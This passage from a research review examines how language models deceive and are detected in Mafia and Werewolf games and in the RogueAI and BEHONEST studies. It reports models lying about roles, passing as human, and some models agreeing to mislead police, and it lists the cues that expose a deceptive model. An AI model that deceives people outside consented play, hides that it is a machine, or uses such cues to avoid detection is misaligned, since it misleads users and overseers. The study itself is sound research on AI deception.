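Players who know that exactly one of them is a machine can spend the game looking for whoever seems oddest. Without a warning, they may attribute odd remarks to inexperience. Rahimirad and colleagues did not tell 44 participants about their agents and asked them only to rate the honest players' contributions, so we can't tell how many noticed the agents. The experts who played with MaKTO had no warning at first, but being asked to label every player as human or AI would soon have made them suspicious. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would have to put the same agent in games with and without one.

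The Mafia games were in English, and some players were not native speakers, which Eckhaus and colleagues suggest may have helped their classifier separate human messages from the model's. MaKTO played in Chinese, in a game where experts give long speeches full of set phrases that a model can copy. A ten-word message would stand out far less there than in a chat where most people write four words. The two studies differ in both language and format, so either could explain some of the difference in results.

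Experienced Werewolf players did not find MaKTO easy to spot, although they caught GPT-4o about three times in four. MaKTO had learned from skilled players like them. Familiarity with AI may not help much either. According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between people's accuracy and their age, their knowledge of language models or how often they used chatbots.

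Language models can be worse than people at spotting the machine. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) studied middle-school pupils who tried to identify AI agents during a live social deduction game. Three models that read the transcripts, including Qwen3.5-27B, beat chance but had a clearly lower F1 than people. Their performance often levelled off or fell as the conversation got longer. These models were only prompted, whereas the classifier that scored 0.98 on the Mafia messages was trained on labelled examples of the same agent's writing.

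### Recognising a machine and catching a liar

In *RogueAI*, people know from the start that they are talking to machines and only have to work out which one is deceptive. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, about a fictional incident such as an offensive email. One copy was allowed to deceive them, while the other had to tell the truth. Visitors could ask each copy up to four questions, and neither copy saw the other's answers.

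They picked the deceptive copy in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%. Exactly one of the two copies was deceptive, so chance is 50%, and the 95% interval of about 52% to 61% lies just above it. That is a d′ of 0.24, the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for people judging other people's lies. Naming the Llama agent correctly 59.6% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. The tasks and models are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that people can recognise a machine far more easily than they can tell whether it is deceiving them.

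The deceptive copy's wording did contain clues. It hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful copy. Cui and colleagues also found that model werewolves hedged more than villagers. The deceptive copy asked questions back three times as often as the truthful one and gave slightly shorter answers. A logistic regression using these features and the number of ellipses identified the deceptive copy 75.6% of the time. Choosing the copy that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

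Most visitors concentrated on facts instead. In about 65% of sessions they asked both copies mostly the same questions, but this did not make them significantly more accurate. Visitors who accused a copy directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest. But the regression had a large advantage over the visitors, who had no training, because it was fitted to hundreds of sessions with the same model and the same three stories. People who played repeatedly and saw the answer each time might also learn to notice the hedging.

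### From recognition to votes

Players who recognise a machine may vote against it for that reason alone. Eckhaus and colleagues don't report whether the people who recognised their agent had voted against it, but their averages allow a rough check.

The agent doesn't seem to have been removed from games unusually early, even though most people could identify it by the end. It sent 10.05 messages per game and 4.28 per daytime phase, so it took part in about 2.3 days of each game. The games averaged 4.86 phases, counting both days and nights, and each phase normally removes one player, so a player removed at random would take part in about two days. The 2.3 figure may be slightly too high, because the 10.05 messages could include some the agent sent at night as a mafioso.

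Players had good reason not to vote against the agent just because it was a machine. It was a bystander in most games, and voting it out of those games would have helped the mafia. Some players may also have recognised it only late in the game or after they had been eliminated.

The agent may also have avoided being voted out by not talking too much. The most talkative player in a phase was the most likely to be voted out, and the scheduler kept the agent's share of the messages close to average. Eckhaus and colleagues report that, in both roles, the agent won about as often as people did. But if roles were assigned at random, it would have been a mafioso in only about five of the 21 games, too few to show how well it hid that role.

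A machine can also be voted out for reasons unrelated to being a machine. In a game that Ye and colleagues print, copies of MaKTO played all the honest roles against three human werewolves. The real Seer spoke first and kept it short. One werewolf then claimed to be the Seer and gave a longer speech with advice for the Guard and the Witch. The Witch took the real Seer's short speech as a sign of a werewolf, and the group voted the Seer out. The copies realised their mistake the next day and went on to win.

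To learn whether players vote against an agent because they recognise it as a machine, researchers would have to count the votes against it separately for each role and also ask players before each vote which of the others they think are machines. They could then compare the votes of players who had recognised the agent with the votes of those who had not. If recognition made players more likely to vote against the agent only when it was a deceiver, they might be using the same clues to tell that it is a machine and which side it is on.

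## How far a game baseline reaches: which people and which lies

All of these results come from comparing a model with one particular group of people who were lying or looking for lies in a game. Comparing the same model with a different group could reverse the verdict. Mafia players have also agreed that some of them will lie, so a model that lies well in the game may behave differently towards people who have not agreed to being lied to.

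### Which people set the baseline

Yoo and Kim found that GPT-4 picked out deceivers more accurately than people did. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, did so less accurately than people. OpenAI's models probably hadn't got worse. The first comparison used paid recruits who gained nothing by catching the mafia, and the second used experienced players. The table sets these two groups side by side, along with other pairs whose results differ widely:

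| Measure | One group | Another group |
|---|---|---|
| Honest players' votes that named a deceiver | Paid recruits, Mafia: 30.7% | Experienced players, Werewolf: 76.7% |
| Identity declarations that were false | Novices, One Night: 18.9% | Experienced players, One Night: 51.6% |
| Footage of each player telling lies and truths | People in drug treatment, Werewolf: 87 seconds | Students, Werewolf: 604 seconds |

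Some of the gap in the first row comes from the rules. In the nine-player game, three of an honest player's seven possible targets are werewolves after one death, so guessing would score 43% at the first vote. A Seer can also check whether a player is a werewolf. But the experts scored far above guessing, unlike the recruits. Researchers would have to test novices in the nine-player game to find out how much of the gap is due to skill.

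The second row matters for comparing how often models and people lie. A model whose identity declarations were false 35% of the time would seem to lie much more often than the novices but less often than the experienced players.

The last row comes from a single project. Yang and colleagues required students to pass a test on the rules before playing, whereas most of the people in drug treatment had to learn the game first. The groups also differed in age, sex and number of players per game, so we can't tell from the figures why one group produced seven times as much footage per person. Even so, the difference shows that "humans playing Werewolf" is too broad a description of a baseline.

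Researchers also affect the baseline by choosing whom to exclude, as He and colleagues did with their questionnaire. Excluding the silent bystanders from the games of Ibraheem and colleagues raises the number of messages a typical human bystander seems to send.

### Average, expert and best players

An *average baseline* is the mean score of everyone in a group. An *expert baseline* is the mean score of people chosen for their experience or past results, and a *best-player baseline* is the top individual score. A model can score above the average baseline but below the other two.

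Baselines taken from the best player are the easiest to get wrong, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose twenty people each have a 40% chance of voting correctly. If each casts ten votes, the best of them will score about 69% on average. A model that was right 60% of the time would then appear worse than the best human, even though its underlying ability was much better than that of all twenty. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best players from one set of games and scoring them on another. Luck can also inflate the top model's score when a study tests a dozen models and compares the best one with the average person.

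If the concern is that a model might mislead the public, the human baseline should come from people with no special practice. Experts are a better choice for testing whether a model adds anything to what a skilled human deceiver could already do. In either case, the model and the humans need to face the same opponents, because a model that fools novices has not matched an expert who fools other experts.

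### A bluff scored as dishonesty

In *BEHONEST*, a benchmark for the honesty of language models, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) took a strict view of lying in games. One of its ten tests is Werewolf, for which they wrote 162 prompts. Each prompt explains the rules, tells the model that it is a werewolf in a six-player game and gives some discussion written by GPT-4o. In one prompt, the Seer has just exposed the model, and the prompt asks for the model's statement "to achieve victory in the game".

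GPT-4o also judged the answers, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. An answer that revealed the werewolf's identity counted as honest, whatever else it contained. The judge could call any other answer a lie for reasons such as hiding the role, accusing an innocent player or being vague to avoid suspicion, so an answer could be labelled a lie even if it contained nothing false.

The benchmark also contains stories about a burglar. In two of them, the model can protect a valuable object by misleading the burglar. In another, the burglar hides stolen goods and asks the model to mislead the police. The table gives the share of answers that the judges classed as lies. The overall score averages the game, the burglar stories and two tests of whether a model changes its opinion to please the user. Lower scores count as more honest. The burglar column and the last column are calculated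 from the published results.

| Model | Werewolf | Misleading the burglar | Misleading the police | Overall score | Overall score without Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.9% | 100% | 0% | 55.7 | 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.6% | 97.5% | 0% | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.5% | 100% | 62% | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.1% | 100% | 100% | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 61.7% | 60% | 86% | 52.9 | 49.9 |
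| Llama 2 13B | 6.8% | 62% | 100% | 42.3 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.0% | 68% | 98% | 49.2 | 55.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.0% | 93% | 98% | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 32.1% | 93% | 100% | 52.0 | 58.7 |

With Werewolf included, Llama 2 13B appears the least deceptive model and GPT-4o ranks fifth. Without it, they swap places, so first place depends on whether a werewolf's bluff counts as a lie.

Llama 2 13B doesn't seem to have scored low in the game because it refused to lie on principle. Chern and colleagues found that it tended to reveal its role with phrases such as "as one of werewolves". It also agreed to mislead the police every time, whereas GPT-4o never agreed to.

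### Whether a werewolf who lies is dishonest

On one view, the werewolf is dishonest because it says things it knows to be false and wants the other players to believe them. By the definitions that Ibraheem and colleagues use, it lies, and if the others believe it, it also deceives them. The other players have consented to this, so nobody should resent it, but the statements are still insincere. There is also a practical reason to count such lies. If calling something a game is enough to make a model deceive, a person who wants help with a fraud can describe the fraud as a game.

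The opposing view is that honesty depends on what listeners are entitled to rely on. Players aren't entitled to assume that "I'm a villager" is true, because the rules give some of them a reason to say it when it's false. A werewolf who confesses on the first day spoils the game and lets down its partner, without being more honest in any way the other players would value. In the *BEHONEST* prompts, the other players are fictional and the person who wrote the prompt already knows the model's role, so nobody ends up with a false belief.

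The second view fits an ordinary game better, but it relies on the players' consent, and players who consent to lies about roles don't automatically consent to other lies. The experts who played against MaKTO had not agreed to play with machines. If one of them had sincerely asked an agent whether it was a bot, a false denial would not have been part of the game. The worry about disguised frauds is also reasonable, but it needs a different test, which would present a real deception as a game and check whether the model notices.

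### What a model can do and what it will do

The best argument for taking game results seriously outside games is that a deceiver in Werewolf needs the same abilities as a fraudster. Both must keep a false story consistent, work out what others believe and respond to accusations. A model that shows these abilities in a game has them, even though the rules allowed it to lie.

The abilities may still transfer poorly. A Werewolf agent can learn set phrases and standard bluffs that are useless elsewhere. Deception could also be easier outside the game, because players expect lies while people in ordinary conversation tend to believe what they hear. But it could also be harder, because people can check a claim about a payment or a qualification against records, which players usually can't do when someone claims to be a villager.

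Even if the abilities transfer fully, having them doesn't show that a model would use them without permission. GPT-4o hid its role in 157 of 162 prompts but never misled the police. Across the nine models, those that lied more often in Werewolf tended to mislead the burglar more often (a rank correlation of 0.63) and the police less often (−0.74). Nine models from five families are too few to establish a general pattern, and several of the scores are tied at or near 100%. Still, these results don't support the idea that a model that bluffs well in a game is more willing to help a criminal.

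A low score is just as hard to interpret. Some Llama 2 models tried to mislead the burglar but failed. One answer that counted as honest included the explanation "I am creating a red herring that will mislead the burglar", so that model was willing to deceive but unable to. Another model might be able to deceive but hold back because of its safety training, as Milkowski and Weninger suggest for their Among Us players. To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask the model to explain privately what each player believes and which statement would mislead them. A model that explains this correctly but doesn't make the statement is able to deceive but isn't doing so.

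### What people have at stake

Lies told in laboratory experiments are often even less like ordinary lies than those told in games. Yang and colleagues cite a review of brain-imaging experiments on deception, which found that the tasks most often lacked a participant's own intention to lie, followed by social interaction. Werewolf has both, but it usually lacks serious consequences, since a werewolf who gets caught only loses a game.

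The consequences of a lie affect how detectable it is, according to *Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003), which combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense than people telling the truth, and their accounts were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. Many of the signs had little or no connection with lying. The others were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when success mattered to their identity rather than earning them money or goods, and when the lies were about wrongdoing.

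Game lies are therefore likely to leave weaker traces than serious ones. The mafiosi on Mechanical Turk had no money at stake, and the students filmed by Yang and colleagues were offered 10 yuan, which is the weaker kind of motive. Regulars on the Mafiascum forum may care more about their reputation as players, yet the cues there were all close to chance. Writing hides tension, and regulars have had practice. No player in any of these games was lying about something they had really done wrong.

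Bond and DePaulo found that strong motivation can make truthful speakers, as well as liars, look less honest, so people wouldn't necessarily catch more liars when the stakes are high.

It is unclear what would count as a stake for a model. *RogueAI* told both copies of GPT-4.1 that the detective would permanently shut off whichever one seemed guilty, and that their survival depended on convincing the detective. Because both copies received the same warning, the experiment can't show whether the warning changed how they lied. Researchers would need to run some sessions without the warning to find out.

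The subject of the lie may matter too. Visitors found the deceptive copy in 59.9% of sessions about an offensive email and 55.4% of those about stolen bank details. In a third story, where the copy also had to pretend to be a superhero, they found it in 46.7%. This story is the closest to the game, because a werewolf's main lie is also about who it is. But differences this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

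### A comparison that would reach further

A better study would have the same people and the same models play both roles many times, with roles dealt at random. Each player's honest games would then be the control for their deceptive ones. Suppose a person draws an average of 1.2 votes from honest players as a werewolf and 0.8 as a villager, while a model draws 1.5 and 1.4. Being a werewolf adds 0.4 votes for the person but only 0.1 for the model, which suggests that the model hides the role better, even though it draws more votes as a werewolf. Other players distrust the model in either role, perhaps because it sounds like a machine.

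A human baseline should include both novices and experts, and each group should face deceivers from both groups. Otherwise, a strong deceiver among strong detectors could win as often as a weak deceiver among weak detectors.

Messages should have the same length limit for everyone. Even small differences in length can reveal a deceiver, as in *RogueAI*, where the deceptive copy's answers were about four words shorter on average. A limit would not remove every clue, because the strongest predictor in the study's classifier was how often a copy asked questions back.

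Researchers need to label each statement as well as the speaker's role. The software records what every player has seen, so researchers can judge each claim against what the speaker knew, as Kang and colleagues did. Players could also mark their own misleading statements, as in the Diplomacy games, which would catch true statements meant to deceive.

For people, the stakes should include money that depends on the result and something that affects their standing, such as a public ranking. Yang and colleagues warn that simulating high-stakes deception raises serious ethical concerns, so the stakes would have to be modest. Models could play some games with a stated consequence and some without.

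The judges should not know the players' roles or which players are machines. The coders in the Chinese film project and the judge in the *BEHONEST* game knew the speakers' roles.

All of this would still measure permitted lying. To learn whether it predicts anything else, the same players would need a second task in which nobody has allowed them to lie. People could take a quiz on which they are able to cheat and then answer questions about it, although experiments of this kind produce few lies. A model could work as an assistant whose honest report would reveal that it had missed its target. Researchers would then correlate each player's results in the game with their conduct in the second task. For a true correlation of r, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about

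n = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ artanh(r)]² + 3

players, which is 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for one of 0.3. Recruiting 85 people is easy enough. Finding 85 models that are independent of one another is much harder, since many share a developer, training data or a parent model.
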